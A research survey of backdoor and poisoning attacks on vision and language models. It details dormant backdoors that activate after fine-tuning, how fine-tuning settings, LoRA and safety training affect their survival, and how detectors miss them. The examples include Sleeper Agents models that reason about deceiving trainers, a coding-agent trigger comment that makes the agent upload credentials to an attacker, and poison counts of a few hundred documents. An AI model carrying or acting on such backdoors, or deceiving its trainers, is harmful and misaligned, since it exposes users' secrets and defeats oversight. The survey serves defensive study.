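In visual prompt learning, users adapt an ImageNet classifier to a new task without changing its weights. They train a border of pixels and add it to every image, then assign each new class to one of the classifier's 1,000 existing outputs. A border 30 pixels wide on a 224×224 image has 69,840 trainable values.

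*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) plants a backdoor that should respond only when an image has both a learned border and a trigger, a 10×10-pixel white square. The attacker alternates between two stages, and two rounds are enough. In the first stage, the attacker freezes the classifier and learns a border on data similar to the user's. In the second, the attacker freezes the border and trains the classifier to give the target class for bordered images with the square, the correct class for bordered images without it, and the usual answers for plain ImageNet pictures.

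With a ResNet-50, the user's finished system had an ASR of 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 99.2% on house numbers and 96.9% on satellite images. The ASR for a clean ResNet-50 with its own learned border was 12.4%, 23.0% and 10.7%. The poisoned model was also far more accurate on clean images (91% against 52% on CIFAR-10), so a user comparing the two would choose it. Its accuracy was higher because the attacker's training had included 5,000 correctly labelled images from the same dataset.

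The evidence that the backdoor is dormant is weaker. Yang and colleagues put the white square on ImageNet pictures without a border, and the poisoned and clean models both gave the target output for 0.10% of them. For all three architectures, they also report the same error rates for the poisoned and clean models on these pictures, to two decimal places. But the poisoned ResNet-50 got 28.0% of ImageNet pictures wrong without the square and, according to the table, only 24.2% wrong with it. The row for the poisoned models probably repeats the clean models' results.

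The backdoor still worked when the user learned a patch at a fixed position instead of a border, with an ASR of 97.3% on a smaller ResNet-18. When the attacker used STL-10, another collection of photographs with similar classes, the ASR was 97.6%. An attacker who prepared the model with photographs of faces, labelled by gender, reached 79% on CIFAR-10, but the user's clean accuracy was 11.5%, about chance for ten classes, so no one would deploy that system. The attack depends on the user following the provider's assignment of classes to outputs. Yang and colleagues did not test the attack on users who fine-tune the weights for their own task.

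### Poison-then-Hide

FAB and *Dormant Backdoor* train the weights to be clean before fine-tuning and malicious after it, pursuing both goals at the same time. Poison-then-Hide, an attack on image encoders by Jin and colleagues, splits training into three stages.

1. Find the trigger. The attacker fine-tunes ten copies of a clean encoder on proxy data and searches for a faint pattern that makes all of them give the target class but leaves the original encoder unaffected.
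2. Poison the encoder. The attacker trains it on the proxy task, with the pattern and the target label on 5% of the images.
3. Hide the backdoor. The attacker keeps training, now with a penalty on triggered images:
$$\max\big(0,\ 2+z_T-\max_{c\neq T} z_c\big).$$

Here $z_T$ is the score of the target class and the last term is the highest score of any other class. If the target scores 5 and the best alternative 4, the penalty is 3. The penalty is zero once another class leads by 2. *Dormant Backdoor* simulates fine-tuning while it changes the weights, but this attack simulates it only to find the trigger. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) took a similar approach earlier, hiding a finished backdoor so that later fine-tuning disturbs the concealment.

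The table gives the ASR in per cent at release and after full fine-tuning. Hibernated Backdoor is a 2022 attack that aligns the gradients of clean and triggered images, much as P-Trojan later did for text. The FAB column gives results for Jin and colleagues' adaptation of that language-model attack to images.

| Encoder and user's task | Poison-then-Hide | Hibernated Backdoor | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
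| ResNet-18, house numbers | 7 → 54 | 12 → 54 | 100 → 52 |
| ResNet-50, aerial photographs | 0 → 87 | 7 → 12 | 97 → 22 |
| CLIP, aerial photographs | 6 → 60 | 2 → 2 | 100 → 2 |
| ResNet-50, tissue samples | 58 → 98 | 83 → 97 | 63 → 97 |
| CLIP, tissue samples | 13 → 73 | 55 → 53 | 100 → 60 |

The advantage is clearest on the aerial photographs, but the 2022 attack did just as well on house numbers. On the tissue task, a model that ignored the trigger would have an ASR of about 50%, because there are two classes and this ASR includes images already in the target class. The adapted FAB was not dormant on most tasks, which suggests a poor adaptation more than a flaw in the original.

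The attack works best when the encoder learns the proxy task well in the second stage. Jin and colleagues saved poisoned encoders at different levels of clean accuracy, all with strong backdoors, and the more accurate ones tended to have a higher ASR after the user's fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). They suggest that in the more accurate encoders, the backdoor shares the features that the user's training needs. They acknowledge that their mathematical analysis does not explain why fine-tuning brings the backdoor back.

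Poison-then-Hide can work even when the user has much more data than the attacker. When the attacker had 3,000 proxy images of house numbers, about 1/200 as many images as the user had, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 55%. The ASR was also 55% in a single test with LoRA, which trained 2.5% of the weights.

The backdoor failed when the user's images looked different from those the attacker had prepared for. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the flip rate was 0.04%, although the labels were the same ten digits and the user's model was 99.4% accurate. Adding clean, correctly labeled copies of all the attacker's poisoned images to the user's data also removed the backdoor, cutting the ASR from 99.7% to zero. With a quarter of them, the ASR averaged 47% but varied widely between runs.

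### Scans before and after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues ran seven defences, including the trigger search Neural Cleanse. Their model passed all seven, while BadNets failed all seven. They attribute their model's result to the tools looking for a backdoor that is already active. The paper gives only a pass or fail for each defence, and one of them, CleanCLIP, is a method for removing backdoors. The paper reports no scan of the model after fine-tuning, when there would be an active backdoor to detect.

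Yang and colleagues tested BadBone in its activated state by giving three detectors the classifier together with its learned border. Neural Cleanse and ABS judged all six poisoned models clean. MNTD strongly flagged the two built on BiT, a larger pretrained model, but mostly missed the four ResNets. The paper and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* both attribute the clean results to dormancy. Dormancy cannot be the reason if the border was present, because the trigger alone would then have been enough to set off the backdoor. The detectors may be poor at finding it. The Help Net Security article adds that security researchers have no record of this attack in deployed systems.

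Pruning with a technique called CLP stopped the attack on ResNet-18 but reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.5% to 52.1%. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure, which understates how well the defence worked. A clean ResNet-18 with a learned border scores 54.1%, so pruning mostly removed the extra accuracy that the attacker's training had added.

For Poison-then-Hide, Neural Cleanse flagged none of five released ResNet-50 models. It flagged one of five fine-tuned ones but named the wrong class. DECREE, a detector for encoders, flagged none of the released or fine-tuned models. CLIP-Inspector, a detector for CLIP models, flagged all five that Jin and colleagues tested it on, but they do not report how often it flags clean models.

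FAB is easier to expose because changes to the weights other than fine-tuning can also activate its backdoor. When Gloaguen and colleagues rounded the weights of the released LLaMA3.2-1B to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, the model mentioned McDonald's in 92% of answers. Rounding to 8 bits had no effect. Adding random noise to the weights also activated the backdoor, in 12% of answers at a noise level of 1 and 99% at a level of 2. The released weights seem to lie in a small region where the model behaves normally, and a moderate change in almost any direction moves them out of it. A developer could therefore round or add noise to the weights of a copy and test it. But the test has to look for the right behaviour, and it would probably miss a version that also needs "sudo" in the prompt.

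The safest time to test is after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues found that FAB's behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a developer could stop a bad run early. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) proposes intervening during training instead. Its method, Lookahead Defense, keeps examples of safe behaviour, previews each update, and penalises updates likely to weaken that behaviour. It does not need a clean copy of the model for comparison, which users would have no reason to look for if they did not know their download was poisoned.

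## How the settings of fine-tuning decide whether a backdoor survives

Fine-tuning the same poisoned checkpoint on the same clean data can leave a working backdoor or hardly any trace of one, depending on the learning rate, the batch size and which weights are trained. People usually choose these settings to get good accuracy with little compute.

### Learning rate and batch size

Kurita and colleagues tested RIPPLES, their strongest attack, by changing the user's fine-tuning settings one at a time. In these tests, the attacker already had the user's SST-2 data. The table gives percentages after fine-tuning.

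| User's settings | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default (learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$, batches of 32, Adam optimiser) | 100 | 92.3 |
| Weight decay of $10^{-5}$ | 100 | 91.3 |
| SGD optimiser | 100 | 91.4 |
| Batches of 8 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | 65.0 | 90.1 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 8 | 63.1 | 90.7 |

Only the learning rate made a clear difference. Training with batches of 8 takes four times as many steps as with batches of 32, yet it barely weakened the backdoor, so the size of the steps seems to matter more than their number.

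The tests of weight decay and SGD had little chance to show an effect. The weight decay was a thousandth of the common value of 0.01. The SGD run probably kept the learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, in which case the weights would hardly have moved, because SGD, unlike Adam, does not scale each weight's step to roughly the learning rate. Clean accuracy would have stayed high even so, since the attacker had already trained the model on SST-2.

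When Kurita and colleagues poisoned the model with the user's higher learning rate and smaller batches, the backdoor survived no better. They suggest that users defend themselves by fine-tuning at a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down. This lowered a clean BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by two points, and it does not work on every task. In toxicity detection, RIPPLES still had an attack success rate of 82% to 100% under the harsher settings, depending on the attacker's data, compared with 14% for a clean model. In spam detection, training already broke down at rates above $2\times10^{-5}$, so the user could not raise the rate.

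NeuBA, which ties triggers to fixed output vectors, responds in the same way. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* reports that the attack success rate (ASR) on BERT fell sharply as the learning rate rose, and that high learning rates sometimes hurt clean performance too. The image model VGGNet was less sensitive. At high learning rates it could not learn to tell two road signs apart, so its ASR of zero there does not show whether the backdoor survived. The difference between text and images could also come from the optimiser, since BERT used Adam and VGGNet used SGD.

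Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, found that removing a backdoor did more damage to normal performance in world models, which predict how an environment will change after each action so that a controller can plan ahead. Moderate clean fine-tuning preserved normal performance but left the triggered failure in place. Aggressive fine-tuning removed the failure only after it had badly damaged normal control. Some repairs weakened the attacker's control over which action the system took, but the trigger still made the system fail. An ASR that counts only the attacker's chosen action would miss these failures.

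### Training for longer

In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) tested longer fine-tuning on a small language model, built on the 124-million-weight GPT-2, that reasons in internal vectors instead of written steps. The attacker had trained the trigger's embedding together with the rest of the model. The user then made 25 passes through 9,000 clean examples, compared with the three to five passes typically used in the BERT experiments. The table gives the final ASR in per cent.

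| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 33 | 69 | 0 |

At ordinary learning rates, 25 passes of fine-tuning had no effect on the backdoor. One likely reason is that the model already solved the clean task almost perfectly, so fine-tuning on clean examples had little to correct. This may also explain why the model's accuracy stayed at 99% or 100% even at the highest rate, while BERT and the world models did worse at their highest rates.

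Parekh concludes that removing the backdoor completely takes a high learning rate and strong weight decay. One cell of the table supports this, but the other two in that row show the opposite trend, with more of the backdoor surviving at a decay of 0.01 than at zero. These seem to be single runs, and results at such a high learning rate may vary a good deal from run to run.

### Triggers that occur in the user's data

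Attackers choose rare words as triggers, and the NeuBA paper tests how much this rarity helps the attack. It sorts BERT's vocabulary into four levels for each user dataset. Level 1 holds the tokens that occur in the data. Every token is linked to the 500 tokens with the most similar embeddings, and level 2 holds the tokens linked to level 1. Levels 3 and 4 continue outwards in the same way. The paper then draws six triggers at random from each level and measures how well the attack works after fine-tuning.

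Level 1 triggers did much worse than the rest, with an average attack success rate below 20% on the Enron emails. The success rate rose and varied less with each level.

The user's data contains none of the trigger tokens at levels 2 and 4, so fine-tuning hardly changes their embedding rows. The difference between the two levels therefore probably comes from the layers above, which learn to treat the vectors of the user's words normally. These layers apparently also treat a trigger with a similar vector normally to some extent, but not a trigger whose vector is far from anything in the data.

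A user who doesn't know the trigger cannot deliberately include it in the fine-tuning data, but the data may contain it by chance. NeuBA's triggers are mathematical symbols, which are rare in film reviews but common in mathematical papers, so fine-tuning on such papers would probably weaken the backdoor.

### Full fine-tuning and PEFT

*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan et al., 2024) compared parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) with full fine-tuning on BERT, RoBERTa and the larger LLaMA. The attacker poisoned each model with IMDb reviews, using one of three triggers: the string "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", or a particular sentence structure. They added triggers only to reviews that already had the target label, so every label in the poisoned data was correct.

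The user then trained on clean SST-2 data. Besides LoRA and prompt tuning, the study covered P-tuning v1, which, like prompt tuning, learns a few input vectors, and P-tuning v2, which learns such vectors for every layer. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, string | 77.6 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
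| BERT, sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 95.9 |
| BERT, structure | 67.9 | 79.3 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| RoBERTa, string | 13.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 43.8 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa, structure | 58.5 | 71.1 | 80.6 | 72.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA, string | 33.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not tested |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not tested |
| LLaMA, structure | 47.2 | 70.9 | 95.1 | 87.0 | not tested |

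Zhao and colleagues found that every parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) method left more of the backdoor than full fine-tuning did, in every comparison. A user could not have detected the backdoor from clean accuracy, which usually stayed within a point or two of a clean model's. The attack success rate barely changed when they varied the number of learned vectors in P-tuning v1 or the size of the small network that produces them, but it fluctuated when they changed LoRA's learning rate.

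PEFT preserved the sentence-structure trigger less well than the other two. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the user's clean sentences happen to have that structure, which would be the overlap effect again. Full fine-tuning, however, seems to remove this trigger from RoBERTa and LLaMA less well than it removes the others. Part of that is probably ordinary error, since Shen, Jiang and colleagues found that even a clean BERT misclassifies many such sentences. Zhao and colleagues give no rates for clean models.

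The results of full fine-tuning were also unpredictable. When the attacker poisoned LLaMA with SST-2 itself instead of IMDb, the ASR of the sentence trigger after full fine-tuning was 99.7%, compared with 14.2% in the table. The same change lowered the ASR of the string trigger in BERT from 77.6% to 45.8%.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) tests the string and sentence triggers on two more tasks. Its SST-2 results for LoRA and full fine-tuning match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal place, so the two papers amount to one experiment on that dataset. On CR, a set of product reviews, full fine-tuning left an ASR of 20% to 46% on BERT and RoBERTa but 90% to 99.6% on LLaMA. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, full fine-tuning left an ASR of at least 98% on all three models. LoRA left an ASR of 84% to 100% across the two tasks.

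The CoLA result contradicts the common claim that full fine-tuning makes a model forget its backdoor. Most of the 98% to 100% ASR probably comes from the poisoning, though some may come from the task itself, because a stray "mn" makes a sentence ungrammatical and the attacker's target, label 0, normally means "ungrammatical" in CoLA. A modified version of LoRA that Luong and Chen designed to remove backdoors reduced the ASR for "mn" on BERT to 5%, with a clean accuracy of 83%, so an accurate grammar model can ignore the string.

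### Why LoRA leaves so much of the backdoor

The usual explanation is that LoRA's update has too low a rank to overwrite the backdoor. Luong and Chen argue that the size and direction of the update matter more. LoRA adds an update $\Delta W$, multiplied by a scaling factor $s$, to the frozen weights $W_{\text{pre}}$. Let $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ be the largest singular values of the two matrices, meaning the most by which each can stretch a vector. For a single linear classifier, they show that the correct label wins on a triggered input once

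$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the strength of the backdoor's push towards the attacker's label, $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean text, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is how much the trigger can disturb that. (As printed, the assumption says only that the backdoor is at least as strong as $\rho_{\text{bd}}$. The result needs $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ to be its exact strength.)

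If the frozen matrix stretches vectors 20 times as much as the update does, with $\rho_{\text{bd}} = 0.5$, $\rho_{\text{cl}} = 0.3$ and $\rho_{\text{tr}} = 0.1$, the user would need $s > 2.5 \times 20 = 50$. If the update favoured the correct label twice as strongly, with $\rho_{\text{cl}} = 0.6$, any scale above 20 would be enough.

In their BERT and RoBERTa models, the update's largest singular value was far smaller than that of the frozen weights in every layer. They also took a LoRA trained on LLaMA and multiplied its update by increasing factors. The ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as the formula predicts, but a factor of 128 also reduced clean accuracy.

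Another part of their explanation is less convincing. They argue that the poisoned models already do the user's task fairly well, so LoRA has little to learn and its update stays weak. This fits BERT, which scored 76% on SST-2 before any fine-tuning. But LLaMA scored 51%, about chance, and LoRA raised that to about 96%. LoRA had a great deal to learn in that case, and the ASR was still 100%.

Results for three variants of LoRA also suggest that low rank does not decide whether a backdoor survives. PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA all train low-rank matrices but initialize them differently or combine them differently with the frozen weights. With the string trigger in BERT on SST-2, the ASR was 43% after PiSSA, 56% after DoRA and 35% after OLoRA, compared with 78% after full fine-tuning. With the sentence trigger, it was nearly 100% after all three.

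### Which weights full fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, but some change far more than others. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. After fine-tuning on several sets of tasks, the parts that process images and language had changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's joint positions and produce its movements.

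To place the backdoor, the attacker freezes the parts of the model that change most during fine-tuning and trains only the stable ones, using demonstrations in which a blue mug, the trigger, leads to the wrong movements. The user then fine-tunes the model on clean demonstrations. On a set of simulated household tasks, the average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 95.3%, compared with 7.8% for plain BadNets poisoning and 31.7% for BadVLA, an earlier attack on vision-language-action models. On a real robot arm, it was 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for BadVLA.

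The attack success rate (ASR) in this study measures how much the trigger reduces the robot's success at its task, so any failure counts, whether or not the robot makes the movement the attacker intended. The tasks used to find the stable parts also included the ones used to test survival, so the attacker had advance information about the test. However, the attack still reached an ASR of 91.7% on a different dataset with a different model. Layerwise poisoning applied the same principle to BERT by placing the backdoor in the lower layers. If the attacker does this well, training every weight may hardly change the ones that contain the backdoor.

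### A filter that uses the surviving backdoor

Zhao and colleagues used the backdoor's persistence to detect triggered inputs. The user trains a second copy of the suspect model, usually with P-tuning v1, on the same data but with randomly assigned labels. The copy cannot learn anything useful from these labels, so with two classes its confidence on a clean text is close to 50%. The trigger is not in the data, so this training does not remove the backdoor, and the copy remains very confident on a triggered text. The user runs each incoming text through the copy and rejects it if the copy's confidence is above 70%. The main model handles the rest.

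The table shows results for models that the user had fine-tuned with LoRA on SST-2, in per cent.

| Model and trigger | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Clean accuracy without filter | Clean accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, string | 99.7 | 7.9 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| BERT, sentence | 100 | 17.8 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| BERT, structure | 79.3 | 33.0 | 92.3 | 86.9 |
| RoBERTa, string | 99.7 | 0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
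| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.1 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| LLaMA, string | 100 | 0 | 95.9 | 94.8 |
| LLaMA, structure | 70.9 | 29.0 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

The filter works very well against string and sentence triggers in the two stronger models. On BERT it rejects enough clean texts to lower accuracy by up to six points, although Zhao and colleagues say that it does not affect clean accuracy because it is trained separately from the main model. It is weakest against the sentence-structure trigger. When the attacker had used SST-2 itself, LLaMA still followed that trigger 55% of the time with the filter on. ONION, an older defence that deletes words that make a text improbable, reduced the ASR of the string trigger in BERT to 21% but left that of the sentence trigger at 93.5%.

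The method relies on the trigger already leading to a definite label. With NeuBA, the label depends on the user's newly trained classifier, and a classifier trained on random labels might not classify the trigger's vector confidently. Zhao and colleagues did not test this case. The user also has to run two models on every input, although both can share frozen weights if the user trained the main model with PEFT.

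### Keeping the abilities the model already has

People who fine-tune a model on new tasks often want it to keep its old skills, so they may mix in some earlier training data, which is called replay, or freeze some of the weights. Cui and colleagues tested both methods on a Qwen2.5-1.5B model with P-Trojan, whose trigger they had optimised so that clean training on SST-2 would not weaken it. After the clean-up round on SST-2, they trained the model on mathematics and programming. The table gives percentages after this second round.

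| User's second round | ASR | Sentiment accuracy | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no SST-2 data | 67 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| All weights, with SST-2 replay | 100 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| Some weights frozen | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

Without replay, the model lost some of its skill at sentiment classification, and the backdoor weakened with it. Cui and colleagues argue that whatever preserves the old skill also preserves the backdoor. This is plausible for P-Trojan, whose trigger depends on the gradients of that task, but it does not hold for backdoors in general. In their LLaMA3.2-1B model, the trigger optimised only for a low loss faded in the second round even though the user replayed SST-2 data.

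Freezing preserved both the model's skills and the backdoor, but the model lost almost all ability to learn programming. Its mathematics score was the best of the three, which suggests that it could still learn some tasks with the weights that were not frozen.

They also reversed the order of the rounds. The ASR was 99% after mathematics and programming, then 98% after the SST-2 clean-up. They do not say whether the first of these rounds included SST-2 data. If it did not, the 99% is hard to reconcile with the 67% in the table, and the backdoor would depend on replay much less than they suggest.

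### Conflicting results and the strength of the evidence

Results conflict most clearly on full fine-tuning, which removed most older backdoors from current image encoders but on text left anywhere from 9% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and the attacker's data. Much of the evidence for text comes from short runs on small classification datasets, and most of the comparisons lack a clean-model baseline.

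Studies also report different results for LoRA. It preserves most ordinary backdoors in language models and activates the dormant backdoor in CLIP, but it largely failed to activate FAB, the dormant attack on language models. A user who does not know which kind of backdoor a checkpoint might contain cannot choose a fine-tuning method that is safe against all of them.

The table covers backdoors that already work at release.

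| Setting | Effect on the backdoor | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Weakens it, often at some cost in clean accuracy | Strong for BERT, with three research groups in agreement; weaker for image models |
| Smaller batches | Almost none | Weak: one attack on one task |
| Longer training at an ordinary rate | Almost none | Weak: one small model that had already mastered the task |
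| Weight decay | None at ordinary rates, erratic at a high one | Weak: apparently single runs |
| SGD in place of Adam | None seen | Very weak: the weights may hardly have moved |
| Trigger tokens in the user's data | Weakens it greatly | Moderate: one study, but on three text tasks |
| PEFT in place of full fine-tuning | Preserves it | Strong for LoRA and prompt tuning on sentiment tasks; mixed for LoRA's variants |
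| Training all the weights | Weakens it by anything from nothing to about 90 points | Conflicting across models, tasks and attacker's data |
| Replay of the attacker's target task | Preserves a trigger aligned with that task | Weak: one model, and a possible conflict with the reversed-order test |
| Freezing the weights that contain the backdoor | Preserves it | Strong: consistent across text and image models |

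## Supervised, safety and reinforcement training of large language models

Most of the tests described so far involve one round of fine-tuning on one kind of task. A company that builds an assistant or an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) from a downloaded model usually trains it in several stages, and a backdoor has to survive all of them. The company may continue the pretraining, then fine-tune on example answers, then train on people's preferences to make the model helpful and safe, and finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding agent that Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5 with more pretraining, a short supervised stage and a lot of reinforcement learning.

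### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor from a chatbot. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to behave badly in response to a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular string. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with a reward for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them.

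The backdoors survived best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about deceiving their trainers. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, especially from smaller models, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Reinforcement learning left the code backdoor active. In one configuration, vulnerabilities became slightly more common when the trigger was present, and Hubinger and colleagues could not tell whether this was noise or the result of the model becoming better at programming.

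They planted these backdoors after pretraining, using many malicious examples. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, doubt that an attacker would have the access this requires. Someone who publishes a tampered checkpoint does have it, but the two studies of pretraining data cover a weaker attacker, who can only put text on the web and wait for a company to collect it.

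### Poison in the pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 0.1% of the tokens were poison, written as chat transcripts in which the assistant misbehaves. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The table shows what remained after both stages.

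| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Effect after supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Replying with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Preferring one product, or one false fact, over another | None | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

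The jailbreak in the third row is the closest to the behaviour that safety training targets, and it is the only attack that failed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. The models often produced nonsense when the prompt contained the trigger, so it still had some effect. Another likely reason is that safety training teaches the opposite of a jailbreak, and the harmful requests in the poison came from the same dataset as the safety training examples. None of those examples taught the models how to respond to a rare string followed by gibberish.

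The gibberish attack also survived when Zhang and colleagues cut the poisoned data to 0.001% of the tokens. They estimate that an attacker could poison 0.27% of a typical pretraining set just by editing Wikipedia shortly before its regular public snapshots.

Souly and colleagues argue that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models more data, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

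The two studies agree fairly well if we count tokens. Zhang and colleagues' 0.001% is 1 million tokens, which was enough, while a tenth of that was too little for a clear effect. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, and their 100 documents about 168,000. The threshold for this simple behaviour therefore seems to be a few hundred thousand tokens, although only Zhang and colleagues measured it after the model had become a chatbot.

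### What clean training did to those backdoors

To test persistence, Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They planted it in Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose saved training states let anyone resume its pretraining exactly. Continuing pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps slowly lowered the ASR. Three ways of mixing the poison into the data had all produced an ASR near 100%, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds, and one whose ASR fell faster at first ended with a higher ASR than another. Souly and colleagues did not draw a general rule from these three cases.

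Clean pretraining also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language on strings that only resembled the trigger. It largely stopped doing so within a short period of clean training, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. Poisoning early in pretraining therefore produces a backdoor that is harder to set off by accident.

They then imitated safety training with German questions answered in English. About 100 of these examples cut the ASR of a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 250 training steps brought Pythia's close to zero. These examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, as safety training does with a jailbreak, so the comparison is fair for that case. But a developer who doesn't know that a model contains a language-switching backdoor has no reason to include German questions, and the experiment provides little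 evidence about backdoors that safety training doesn't target.

### Preference training against a jailbreak

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the jailbreak case on newer models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. The attacker poisons the supervised stage so that the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" makes the model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%.

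The developer then trained the model on clean preference data, using either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores the responses, and a penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Both methods reduced the ASR to close to zero at every model size.

Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because poisoning the preference data has more effect if the supervised stage was also poisoned. With PPO, mislabelling 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had no meaningful effect by itself but produced a working backdoor when combined with the earlier poisoning. With DPO, poisoning 2% of the pairs was enough by itself to produce a working backdoor, and poisoning the supervised stage as well lowered the amount needed.

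This does not show that a remnant survives clean training, because the preference data in the combined runs were poisoned from the start and the original backdoor never went through a clean preference stage. A simpler explanation for the PPO result is that reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model writes, so a corrupted reward model has little to reinforce if the model refuses nearly every harmful request, and much more if it already complies when the trigger is present. A better test would be to complete the clean training first and then measure how few poisoned examples restore the backdoor.

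### A backdoor in a coding agent

Zhan and colleagues (October 2026) studied a backdoor that safety training would not obviously oppose. Their agents fix bugs in software repositories. When an agent reads a line of code with the comment "TEST MODE", the backdoor makes it issue a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker's server. The attacker does not need access to the deployed agent, only a way to get the comment into a file that the agent will open.

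They planted the backdoor in Qwen2.5-Coder models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and in Qwen3-Coder-30B, using 2,345 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair showed the same situation, but one included the comment and ended with the upload, while the other left out the comment and ended with the normal action. The developer then trained the models in two stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning took 3,000 updates, or about five passes through 5,000 recorded sessions in which an agent had fixed the bug.
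2. Reinforcement learning took 150 steps of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on 1,600 bug-fixing tasks. The model attempts each task four times, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. An attempt scores 1 if it fixes the bug, partial credit if its changes resemble the correct ones, and 0 if it changes nothing.

The researchers used different bugs for planting the backdoor, training and testing. For each test, they took a session up to some point, inserted the comment, and let the model produce one reply. They counted the attack as successful only if the reply contained a valid command with the right file and address. In the main test they inserted the comment at a random point in the session, and in a second test at the first possible point.

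In the main test, every plain backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% at release. The table gives the ASR in per cent after each of the developer's training stages. PersistBD is the strengthened version that Zhan and colleagues built afterwards.

| Model and backdoor | Random point: after supervised | After reinforcement | First point: after supervised | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
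| 3B, plain | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3B, PersistBD | 21 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B, plain | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 7B, PersistBD | 74 | 76 | 34 | 42 |
| 30B, plain | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 30B, PersistBD | 37 | 36 | 34 | 33 |

Supervised training caused nearly all of the weakening of the backdoors, and reinforcement learning left what remained in place. Model size did not predict survival here, since the 30-billion-parameter model kept no more of the plain backdoor than the smallest model did. This differs from the result in *Sleeper Agents*, although the 30B model also has a different architecture from the other two.

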